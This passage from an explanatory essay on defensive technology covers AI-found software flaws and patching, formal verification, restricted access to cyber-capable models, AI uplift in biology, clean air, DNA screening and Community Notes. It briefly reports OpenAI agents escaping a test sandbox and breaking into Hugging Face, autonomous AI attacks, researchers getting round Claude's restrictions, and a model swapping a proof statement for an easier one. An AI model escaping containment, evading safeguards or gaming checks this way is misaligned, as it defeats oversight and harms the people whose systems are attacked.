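A new patch also helps attackers, who can compare the software before and after the change to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) reported that Google found a server on which AI agents did this, and called it the first attack it had observed in which AI found and exploited flaws without human help. The agents used models that ran locally, so no AI company could have ended the attack by closing an account.

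A hypothetical example shows why the speed of patching matters. Suppose that every ten days, half of the remaining unpatched users install a patch. If attackers need 30 days to turn the patch into an attack, one user in eight is still exposed when the attacks begin. If AI cuts that time to four days, about three in four are exposed. To get back to one in eight, half of the remaining users would have to update every 32 hours.

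Attackers can already exploit a newly announced flaw within days. An AI research agent used in an effort to make BeyondTrust's remote-access product safer found a serious flaw in it. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of the announcement, and five more groups followed within a week, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

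In the same research, Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The number of still-secret flaws exploited each month rose from 8 to 11, though it reached 22 in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Google suggested that most of the growth came from flaws that were already public, and that AI tools may have helped attackers study the patches. This explanation fits the account above, but it is a guess, and a count of exploited flaws doesn't measure how many victims each one had.

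The number of flaws made public each month doubled between January and August, from 5,045 to 10,740, but attackers used only about one in 431 of those disclosed during the year. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* adds that automatic numbering inflates the total: about 5,000 entries concerned the Linux kernel, and Google had seen no attacker exploit any of them before they became public. An organisation that cannot install every patch can therefore protect itself quite well by quickly installing the right few, if it can identify them.

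Some organisations cannot install patches quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reported that Dragos, which protects industrial equipment, tested OpenAI's security models on a mock power plant. The models found two previously unknown flaws in software that engineers use to manage the plant's protective equipment. A real plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown before it can safely change such software, however quickly an AI writes the patch.

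### Building software with fewer flaws

Developers can run an AI flaw-finder on every change and hold back the release until they have dealt with the results. This lets defenders search first, with full access to the code, and any flaw they remove before release never needs a patch. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 more that Mozilla rated high severity, so a clean result from one model doesn't mean that a later model will find nothing.

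Developers can also remove whole classes of flaw at once, as Anderson recommended. In C, a programming mistake can let a program read or write beyond the memory it is supposed to use, which is how Heartbleed leaked passwords. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent nearly all such errors, either by rejecting the faulty program before it runs or by stopping it before it accesses the wrong memory. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after its programmers began writing most new code in memory-safe languages, without rewriting most of the old code. These languages don't prevent errors of logic, though. Log4Shell, for example, was a flaw in a program written in Java, which is memory-safe.

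Sandboxing limits the damage from flaws that remain. It runs a program in a closed compartment with only the permissions it needs, so an attacker who takes over a browser tab does not also get the user's files. But the compartment is also software and can have flaws. In OpenAI's tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined several flaws to get out of isolated environments and run code on the host computers. OpenAI's agents had already escaped from a test environment that summer and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

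Formal verification replaces testing with proof. A test tries some inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik*, illustrates the idea with the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before it. The first three are odd, odd and even. The next three must then be

odd + even = odd
even + odd = odd
odd + odd = even

so the pattern repeats for ever, which no amount of checking individual numbers could establish. A computer can check every step of such an argument. Programs are mathematical objects too, so people can prove, for example, that no input will ever make a certain program write outside its own memory.

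The obstacle has been the work needed to write proofs. The seL4 kernel, a small core for an operating system, had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann (2025) gives these figures in *Prediction* and guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. He expects AI to change this. An AI can try for hours without supervision, because the checker rejects any proof that doesn't work, and a person only has to read the statement that it finally proved. That reading is still necessary, since one of Buterin's models replaced the statement he had given it with one that was easier to prove.

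A proof also guarantees only its statement, which may rest on false assumptions. In 2011, researchers found that CompCert, a verified compiler, could produce code containing a number too big for its allotted space, because its developers had assumed that another program would catch the error. In 2025, a partly verified cryptographic library produced different keys from the same input on different machines because of a fault in a part that nobody had finished verifying. Another library from the same project could crash on a malformed message, and its developers had not proved that it wouldn't. Even when software is correct, somebody who measures tiny changes in a chip's power use may be able to recover a key.

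Buterin's deepest reservation about proving software secure is that nobody can completely write down what people mean by "secure", which is that the software won't do anything they would object to. Ten versions of Ethereum's software could be provably equivalent and all contain the same fatal mistake. He therefore treats a proof as one more way of stating what the programmer wants, alongside tests and the code itself, so that a computer can look for contradictions among them. He expects software to divide into a small core that people verify very thoroughly and many less reliable programs running in sandboxes around it.

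### Buterin's endgame

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, claims that cybersecurity ends up strongly favouring defence. He argues that if good tools for finding flaws and verifying code are openly available, developers will find all the bugs before release. He was answering *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superhuman AI may wipe out humanity by 2030. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are.

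He granted that an attacker with sole access to a superhuman flaw-finder would find plenty of flaws in the short term. He also expected bugs to survive where the hard part is working out what people want, and where security matters too little to justify the effort. But he thought neither exception covered bugs that would let an attacker take control of "the thing keeping us alive".

Buterin's main evidence was a trend line of bugs per thousand lines of code, which he extrapolated downwards. The trend line came from a survey by GPT Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. It assumed top-quality security techniques, so it describes what careful developers might achieve, not what most software is like. The total number of bugs can also rise while the rate falls. If bugs per line fall to a tenth while people write twenty times as much code, the number of bugs doubles,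 and he expects AI to produce a great deal of hasty code.

Even a very low flaw rate leaves many flaws in a big program. The Linux kernel has roughly 40 million lines, so it would have about 1,300 flaws at one per 30,000 lines, the highest rate that Ozment and Schechter found in the newer code of the unusually careful OpenBSD project. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced rather more than that. An attacker may need only one. The falling rate therefore does little to support Buterin's conclusion unless it reaches practically zero in the code that matters most, which is why his secure core has to be small.

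Buterin's argument from superintelligence is better. He says that if a hundred million superintelligent AIs could not write a small program without security flaws, people should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as *AI 2027* supposes. This is a fair reply to the scenario, but it requires defenders to have AI nearly as good as the attacker's and enough time to replace the software already in use. He accepts the first requirement, and thinks defence is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead.

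Many people in the industry expect a similar outcome. Writing for Google in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) says that code will eventually be harder to exploit than ever, but that the transition creates "a critical window of risk". Anthropic also expects much safer software after a dangerous period. Both companies sell AI for security work, so their optimism deserves some caution. The serious question is how long the window lasts. If each new model finds flaws that the last one missed, the risk may return with every release until the models stop improving or the important code is so simple that it has no flaws left to find.

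### Who counts as a defender

Defenders-first access means giving a dangerous capability to selected defenders before it becomes generally available. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview because it thought no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which simulate multi-step attacks. The simulations cannot show how the model would perform against an alert security team, but most organisations do not have one. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations that met its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

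OpenAI's equivalent programme is called Daybreak. Approved defenders in its Blue tier get general-purpose models, and those in its Red tier get models specially trained to find and exploit flaws. According to Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors how they use the models and makes them sign legal undertakings. It has also offered defenders $1 billion in credits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*.

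The two tiers differ greatly in practice. In an internal test of advanced requests, such as linking several flaws into one attack, OpenAI's general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2% through Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% through Red. OpenAI kept similar limits on GPT-6 Astra. It had slowed work on that model in August 2026 because it could not rule out that Astra could write working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. In a later test of remote attacks, Astra refused every task through Blue, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity and first offered it only to selected Red customers.

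A head start lets defenders search for flaws before attackers have an equally good tool, but it helps only as far as they repair what they find in that time. If a restricted model reveals 1,000 flaws and people have patched 100 of them when attackers get a similar model, the attackers can look for the other 900. Anthropic expects many companies to have such models soon. Anthropic's unreported findings, more than 23,000 by Garrity's count, would also be a very attractive target for thieves, even if many are minor or mistaken.

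This arrangement fits poorly with d/acc because a company in San Francisco decides who counts as a defender. A bank that it already works with is easier to recognise as one than a lone volunteer who maintains a compression tool. The Vanguard USA reports that security researchers complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Those models are still weaker. On one test of attack skills, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32%, while leading closed American models averaged 76%. But a weaker model can still be more useful than a stronger one that refuses the task.

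Buterin would rather limit what a model can do for everyone than limit who can use it. In October 2026, iProUP reported, he supported the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's decision to leave advanced attack skills out of the training data for Kimi 3.1. He argued that discriminating between uses is much less serious than discriminating between users, and feared a society in which credentials and nationality make some people second-, third- or fourth-class citizens. He also wanted as much time as possible to check old code and verify new code before the most powerful attacks arrive.

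Restricting what a model can be used for treats people equally, but in security work it is hard to separate harmful uses from legitimate ones. A defender often needs a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious, particularly to a maintainer with hundreds of other reports to read. If no model can produce one, careful defenders lose a tool, and attackers lose it only until somebody trains a model that can. Restricting who can use the model keeps the tool available, but somebody has to decide who gets access. That may be acceptable for a few months, while people patch the most important systems. A fixed date for wider access and an independent body to hear appeals would reduce the drawbacks.

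### When the mathematics fails

In September 2026 the AI-risk commentator Liron Shapira gave a 50% chance that the price of Bitcoin would fall by half or more within two years because AI had undermined confidence in its security. Buterin took the opposite side. He was optimistic about cybersecurity in the long term, thought the main problem was getting through the transition, and called the chance of a break in Bitcoin's hash functions or mining system "tiny". He said he was in effect making the bet because roughly 90% of his wealth was already in cryptocurrency (Crowdfund Insider, 2026).

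This shows that he is sincere, but it is a poor test of whether AI favours defenders. He already held the coins and put in no new money. Their price could halve because of interest rates, or double even as hospitals everywhere lost their records to criminals.

A month later Buterin sounded less comfortable. OpenAI had just published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, and Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation warned that somebody might break the elliptic-curve signatures protecting most cryptocurrency before quantum computers can, in the worst case within months. Buterin agreed that AI was a key reason to take this risk seriously. He also saw a good chance that lattice-based cryptography "will take serious hits from the next two years of AI math", The Block reported.

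A lattice is a regular grid of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location is easy in two dimensions but, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions without a secret description of the grid. Cryptographers chose such problems as a main replacement for elliptic curves because even quantum computers don't seem to solve them efficiently. The danger is a better method of solving them. If the best attack on a key took 2¹²⁸ steps and a new method cut this to 2⁹⁰, the attack would take about 275 billion times fewer steps. Larger keys can make up for that kind of loss, but not for a method that solves the whole problem quickly. Buterin recommended larger safety margins for lattices and, where possible, signatures based on hash functions, which scramble data and offer much less mathematical structure to exploit.

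His warning is a forecast based on AI's general progress in mathematics, and AI might equally strengthen confidence in lattices by searching hard for an attack and failing. The warning doesn't strictly contradict the September bet, in which he was confident about hash functions but not about lattices. But he was confident only about problems that Bitcoin could solve without "social consensus". To replace Bitcoin's signatures, its users would have to agree on the change, including what to do with coins whose owners have died or lost their keys.

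Most of the defences above wouldn't stop this kind of failure either. Proofs that a messaging program is secure usually show that reading the messages is at least as hard as solving some mathematical problem. If AI solves the problem, the messages become readable even though the proof is still valid. Everyone who relies on the same mathematics becomes vulnerable at once, but Buterin told people not to rush to replace it, because he had lost more to botched moves to new wallets than to hackers. New software also can't protect encrypted data that somebody has already copied, so he advised privacy projects to keep encrypted data off public blockchains, where anyone can store it until they are able to read it.

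## Defending against engineered disease

Biology is the hardest of Buterin's four domains to defend, partly because nobody can update lungs or a school's ventilation system the way a software company can send a repair to a billion phones overnight. Pathogens also copy themselves, so an attacker who succeeds once may not need to do anything more, while defenders have to stop every outbreak. Computer worms spread on their own too, but people can disconnect their computers, while they have to keep breathing air that may carry a pathogen.

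Buterin pointed out in 2023 that crowded cities, air travel and factory farms make pandemics more likely even if nobody wants one, and that genetic engineering makes deliberate ones possible. Deliberate pandemics worried him partly because a plague, unlike a nuclear missile, doesn't reveal who launched it, so threats of retaliation may not deter an attacker. He wants to make air safer in the way that engineers rid nineteenth-century cities of cholera. Clean water protected residents from a germ that most of them knew nothing about, and nobody had to order them to do anything. The comparison is slightly awkward for d/acc, because a few large waterworks could clean a whole city's water, whereas the owner of every building has to clean its air.

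### How much AI helps attackers

The best experiment so far found that AI gave novices little help with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience eight weeks to work, without a teacher, on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Of these, 76 had only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with safety filters switched off. Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five without it (6.6%).

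With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but at the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, the completion rate was higher among people with AI. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that those models helped novices enormously, but they may well have helped a bit. Everyone also had a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

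AI helped much more with problems that people could solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

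One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that people get only from practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found another in the records of Hong's trial. One task began with a choice that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having chosen correctly, but only 29 used a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41%, not 21%, though some people with bad plans would probably have failed even with workable ones. Models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A new trial might find a larger effect, but nobody seems to have published one.

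AI developers have become less reassuring about their newest models. Anthropic uses two thresholds. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of its policy, says a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Its system card for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 in the same category in July. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that such decisions depend heavily on labour-intensive evaluations, which is a problem when a new model arrives every few months.

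Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* reports that in September Anthropic described five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins, and that some got round its restrictions. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the cases don't prove bad intent. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a weapons project on its own. Quite a few scientists think existing safeguards are sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*.

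Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian that AI amplifies existing expertise. If she is right, the attackers who gain most in the near future will be trained people with good equipment. Checking customers' credentials may not stop them, because their credentials are real, but clean air would protect people regardless of who made the germ.

### Clean air and masks

An infected person breathes out germs at a fairly steady rate, so the amount in a room settles at a level that depends on how quickly something removes them:

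level of germs = rate breathed out / rate of removal

Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, while a filter removes particles from indoor air and returns it to the room. A room with five air changes an hour, the minimum that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends, has about a fifth of the airborne germs of a room with one. A portable purifier costs a few hundred dollars, and people can build one from a fan and furnace filters for less than $100. In 2023, ASHRAE, a society of ventilation engineers, published a standard for infection control in ordinary buildings, but owners don't have to follow it unless officials write it into a building code.

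Reducing the germs in the air does not always reduce infections proportionally. People talking face to face inhale each other's breath before any filter can clean it. If a fifth of transmission happens this way, perfectly clean air everywhere else can cut the total by a factor of five at most. People also leave air purifiers switched off, and CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* gives the answer "Only if they’re used properly".

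UA.News' *Air purification did not reduce infections in 110,000 surgeries* describes a trial in 68 operating rooms, where half the purifiers were dummies and researchers switched the real and dummy modes every four weeks. Purification made no difference to wound infections, complications or deaths. The researchers suggest that airborne bacteria cause few wound infections in modern operating rooms. The trial is weak evidence about flu in a classroom, but it is a good reason to count infections as well as particles.

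*Far-UVC* is ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 200 to 235 nanometres. It inactivates germs but hardly penetrates skin, so lamps can shine directly into an occupied room. Older germicidal lamps use 254 nanometres and usually have to shine above people's heads. *Exploring far-UVC* reports that in one study, far-UVC cleaned the air as well as 184 air changes an hour would have. By the formula above, that would leave 97% fewer germs than five air changes. The effect on illness in ordinary buildings is much less certain. A review by the charity Founders Pledge, *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?*, estimates that germicidal ultraviolet light in general can reduce airborne spread by 30 to 75%.

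*Thoughts on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months* describes the evidence on skin safety as fairly robust within current exposure limits, but the evidence on eye safety as much sparser. The lamps also produce ozone, which can react with other chemicals indoors to form harmful particles. The lamps are getting cheaper but still cost much more than older lamps that do the same job. Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit, wrote in Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025) that no company can afford to produce the evidence that cautious institutions want. Without that evidence there is no official recommendation and hardly any market, so the lamps stay expensive. Blueprint published a research plan in 2025 to break this cycle. According to Longterm Wiki, the plan includes the first large randomised trial, in about 50 real settings.

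Masks work without any change to a building. An N95 respirator has to catch at least 95% of test particles, and in practice most of the leakage is around the edges. If an infected person and the person they are talking to both wear masks that let 10% through, only about 1% of the germs get across. But masks only help if people wear them. In a trial in 600 villages in Bangladesh during the Covid pandemic, a campaign raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. The villagers were given cloth and surgical masks, so a good respirator worn all day would do much better. A 2024 report by Blueprint, which Longterm Wiki quotes, found that manufacturers could not make enough high-quality respirators for a future pandemic. Reusable ones cost tens of dollars and last for years, so governments and households could stockpile them.

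### Detection and vaccines

Most disease tests look for a specific target. The PCR tests that found poliovirus in London's sewage in 2022 worked because scientists knew which virus to look for. Sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, so it can reveal a virus that nobody has seen before. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the reanalysis of Hong's trial, has been sequencing sewage from American cities to look for such viruses. Almost all the genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria and other harmless sources, so laboratories have to read a lot of it to notice a rare virus, which is expensive. Air samples are even harder to work with because they contain much less material.

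If cases double every three days, a detection system ten times as sensitive raises the alarm about ten days sooner. Somebody must then decide whether an unfamiliar genetic sequence is dangerous and persuade others to act. None of these networks has yet caught a new pandemic virus before doctors did, so their value in a real emergency is still unproven.

Buterin hopes that people everywhere could have a nasal-spray vaccine within a month of an outbreak. Chinese scientists published the Covid virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. American regulators didn't authorise a vaccine until December, because testing it on people and building up production took most of the year. Even if AI shortened the design stage to an hour, the total time would hardly change.

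In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days, much less ambitious than Buterin's. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the fastest kind to redesign. But in 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to speed up work on vaccines, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Even a vaccine developed quickly may not stop transmission. The first Covid vaccines prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases in early trials but did far less to stop later variants from spreading.

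### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies, which can refuse dangerous orders. These companies compare each order with a list of sequences linked to pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Screening was voluntary in the United States until 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a policy requiring anyone with federal funding for life sciences to buy from certified suppliers, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. The suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and report suspicious ones. New benchtop machines, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, must block jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full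 effect in October 2027.

Private buyers don't have to comply, though NTI notes that bills in both houses of Congress would cover them. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought some of its key wording was vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it applies only in the United States and doesn't cover machines already in use or other ways of altering DNA. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about the policy's effect abroad, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt the American rules.

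An attacker can get around screening by finding one supplier that doesn't check orders. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to be screening by 2030, and want policies that leave attackers unsure which of the others might let an order through. This means keeping some security information secret, which computer security specialists usually distrust. Secrecy may be sensible here, though, because publishing the name of a careless supplier abroad doesn't fix its screening.

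Screening also depends on a shared gatekeeper. NIST, which ran the AES competition, maintains the list, tests the screening software and sets the standard it must meet. If NIST makes a mistake or runs out of money, every supplier that relies on it is affected. Air filters work without a list or a judgement about the customer, and they work equally well against natural diseases. But people have to install them in millions of buildings, while a gatekeeper can cover a market through a few hundred companies at most.

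### Buterin's eighteenfold reduction

Epidemiologists use R₀ for the average number of people whom each infected person infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. If defences push the actual number, R, below 1, the outbreak dies out. In his reply to *AI 2027*, where the AI attacks with engineered diseases, Buterin estimated that better air could reduce transmission fourfold. Infected people could learn at once that they should isolate, for another factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune defences of the nose and lungs would add a factor of 1.5. Together these make

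4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

though he gave the total only as "perhaps 10-20x". He thought this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. With an R₀ of 15, a typical figure for measles, an eighteenfold reduction gives an R of 0.83, but a tenfold reduction gives 1.5 and measles keeps spreading. His claim therefore holds only towards the top of his own range.

The individual numbers are fairly optimistic guesses. A fourfold reduction from cleaner air is a 75% cut, the top of Founders Pledge's range for ultraviolet light, though Buterin also counts filters and ventilation. A threefold reduction from isolation would mean preventing two-thirds of transmission, but in British surveys during the first year of Covid, fewer than half of people with symptoms said they had fully isolated. Immune boosting has the least evidence of the three, and no product for it is in general use.

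Buterin's total also assumes that the defences are everywhere. The following calculation is this reference's own and drops that assumption. Suppose a share c of the settings where transmission happens has all three defences and the rest have none. Then

R = R₀ × [(1 − c) + c/18]

and R falls below 1 when

c > (18/17) × (1 − 1/R₀)

The coverage needed is 71% for a disease like the original strain of Covid, with an R₀ of about 3, and 99% for measles. The table also shows how these figures change if the defences work less well. The last column keeps Buterin's other two numbers but assumes that cleaner air cuts transmission by only 30%.

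| R₀ | 18-fold reduction | 10-fold reduction | 6.4-fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 59% |
| 3 | 71% | 74% | 79% |
| 6 | 88% | 93% | 99% |
| 15 | 99% | impossible | impossible |

c is a share of transmission, not of buildings, so protecting a crowded bar raises it more than protecting an empty warehouse. If 30% of transmission happens in homes and nobody protects homes, c can't exceed 70%. That is just below the target for an R₀ of 3, even if every office, school and train is perfectly protected.

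The formula also assumes that the three defences don't overlap, although people who isolate at home gain nothing from clean air at work. It treats a setting as either fully protected or not protected at all. It also assumes that people mix at random, which may be the most misleading simplification. If rich cities install all the defences and poor cities install none, a disease with an R₀ of 3 dies out in the rich cities but spreads at full speed elsewhere, and travellers keep bringing it back.

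Partial coverage is still worth having. With half of transmission protected and an R₀ of 3, R is about 1.6, so the disease still spreads, but more slowly. If each round of infection takes five days, one case leads to about 16 new cases in the sixth round, a month later, instead of 729. That could leave time for a quickly developed vaccine to arrive. Every extra filter helps a little, unlike in the software models, where modest effort by both sides helped attackers.

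Buterin adds that the defences would fail if a hostile AI controlled the authorities that run them, hacked the equipment, or persuaded people not to bother with them. The risk of hacking is a good argument for simple equipment, because an attacker on the internet can't switch off a purifier that is controlled only by a switch on the wall.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the opposite. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making one, warned in *Science* that such bacteria might escape most immune defences in people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack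 them.

Buterin acknowledges that his argument doesn't cover mirror life. He thinks mirror life could not give an attacker a sudden, complete victory, and that it is easier to see how to defend against it, but he doesn't explain how. Filters and masks would still catch mirror bacteria, because they trap particles of any kind, and ultraviolet light should still damage the bacteria. The other defences look much weaker. Ordinary sequencing relies on natural enzymes, which can't read mirror DNA, and vaccines depend on an immune system that may barely respond to mirror proteins. The arithmetic above wouldn't apply either, because bacteria that live in soil and water can keep infecting people even if people don't infect each other.

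The scientists' main recommendation was that nobody create mirror bacteria. They thought doing so would take at least a decade and much specialised work, so funders could prevent it by refusing to fund that work while the necessary skills are still rare. This strategy relies on restraint, which Buterin said cannot work forever, but d/acc offers little alternative until someone finds a defence that protects forests and wheat fields as well as indoor spaces.

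## Defending public judgement against manipulation

People disagree about who the attacker is in information defence, whereas they agree that the flu virus is harmful, and everyone in a room benefits from a filter that removes it. Buterin hopes that better tools for telling truth from falsehood will give people less reason to fight over censorship.

Working alone, a program on one person's computer can recognise an infected file but can't determine whether a politician really said something yesterday. As Buterin noted, information defence therefore has to draw on the knowledge of a large group. This is hard to do without letting the group's biggest faction, or the company that runs the website, decide what is true.

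### How Community Notes chooses

Community Notes, Buterin's main example, began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch on what was then Twitter. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. If a simple majority decided which notes appeared, the larger political side could publish its own and block everyone else's.

The company's staff devised an alternative, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe in *Birdwatch*. Their algorithm predicts how rater u will rate note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

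rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall average, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are fᵤ and fₙ, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The algorithm finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings, without any labels for who is on which side, and the resulting viewpoints match left and right fairly closely. X uses only iₙ to decide whether to show a note. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) gives the threshold as 0.40, unchanged from the original.

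Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (so iᵤ is 0), and viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Eighty left-wing and 20 right-wing volunteers rate note A. Everyone on the left finds it helpful and everyone on the right finds it unhelpful, so 80% approve. Fifty volunteers from each side rate note B, and 70% of each side approve. The values that fit are

note A, left: 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1
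note A, right: 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.5) = 0
note B, either side: 0.2 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.7

Note A's own term is 0.3 and note B's is 0.5, so X shows B and keeps A hidden, although A has the higher approval. The example leaves out a penalty that pulls every term towards zero. In the 2022 version, this penalty was five times as strong for μ, iᵤ and iₙ as for the viewpoints, so a note got credit for being helpful only when viewpoint could not explain its ratings.

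Agreement between people who usually disagree doesn't guarantee truth. If both sides believe a myth, a note that repeats it can pass, and a correct note that one side rejects stays hidden. Still, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Allen and colleagues checked notes about Covid vaccines and found 97% entirely accurate. The algorithm also places everyone on a single scale, so it may miss disagreements that don't follow the usual political divide. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X keeps to one scale to avoid reading false patterns into the data.

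Organised groups can interfere too. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had already qualified for display, but it lost that status after about a day. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the campaign worked. New recruits are a particular problem because the basic algorithm treats them as neutral until they have rated enough notes. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that apparently neutral raters can affect a note's score most. X has added safeguards, including a search for groups that rate together, according to *Gaming Consensus* (2026).

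### What the notes achieve

In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed nearly 16,000 Twitter users and showed misleading posts with notes to some and without notes to others. Notes that the algorithm scored highly made people about 26% less likely to agree with a post's main claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. But seeing a note made little difference to whether people judged the post itself accurate. The researchers suspected that some readers accept that a fact is wrong but still feel the post expresses a larger truth.

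Notes also reduce sharing, though findings conflict. In live tests on Twitter, people who could see notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts those notes were attached to. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a note cut the later growth in reposts by 55% for right-leaning posts and 42% for left-leaning ones. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) cites one team's finding that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61%, and another analysis by the same team that found no effect on engagement with misinformation. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that posts with notes draw angrier replies, and that there is some evidence the accounts that posted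 them gain followers.

Delay could explain part of the conflict. If a post gets half its reposts in the first six hours, and a note then appears and halves the rest, the total falls by only 25%. Delays of several hours are plausible. AI systems now write some of the notes, and X sends them lists of posts that users have questioned. Miller and colleagues found that in June 2026, half the posts on even the fastest list were over three hours old when they reached it. Volunteers can start writing sooner, but every note needs ratings before it appears. Slaughter and colleagues found that a very late note may even draw attention to a post that people had stopped sharing.

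Most notes never appear. X showed 18% of the human-written notes in the sample that Li and Bakker (2026) collected for *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, from November 2025 to January 2026. Volunteers' ratings marked only 4% as unhelpful. The remaining 78% or so were undecided because they had too few ratings or the raters didn't agree enough.

### Notes written by AI

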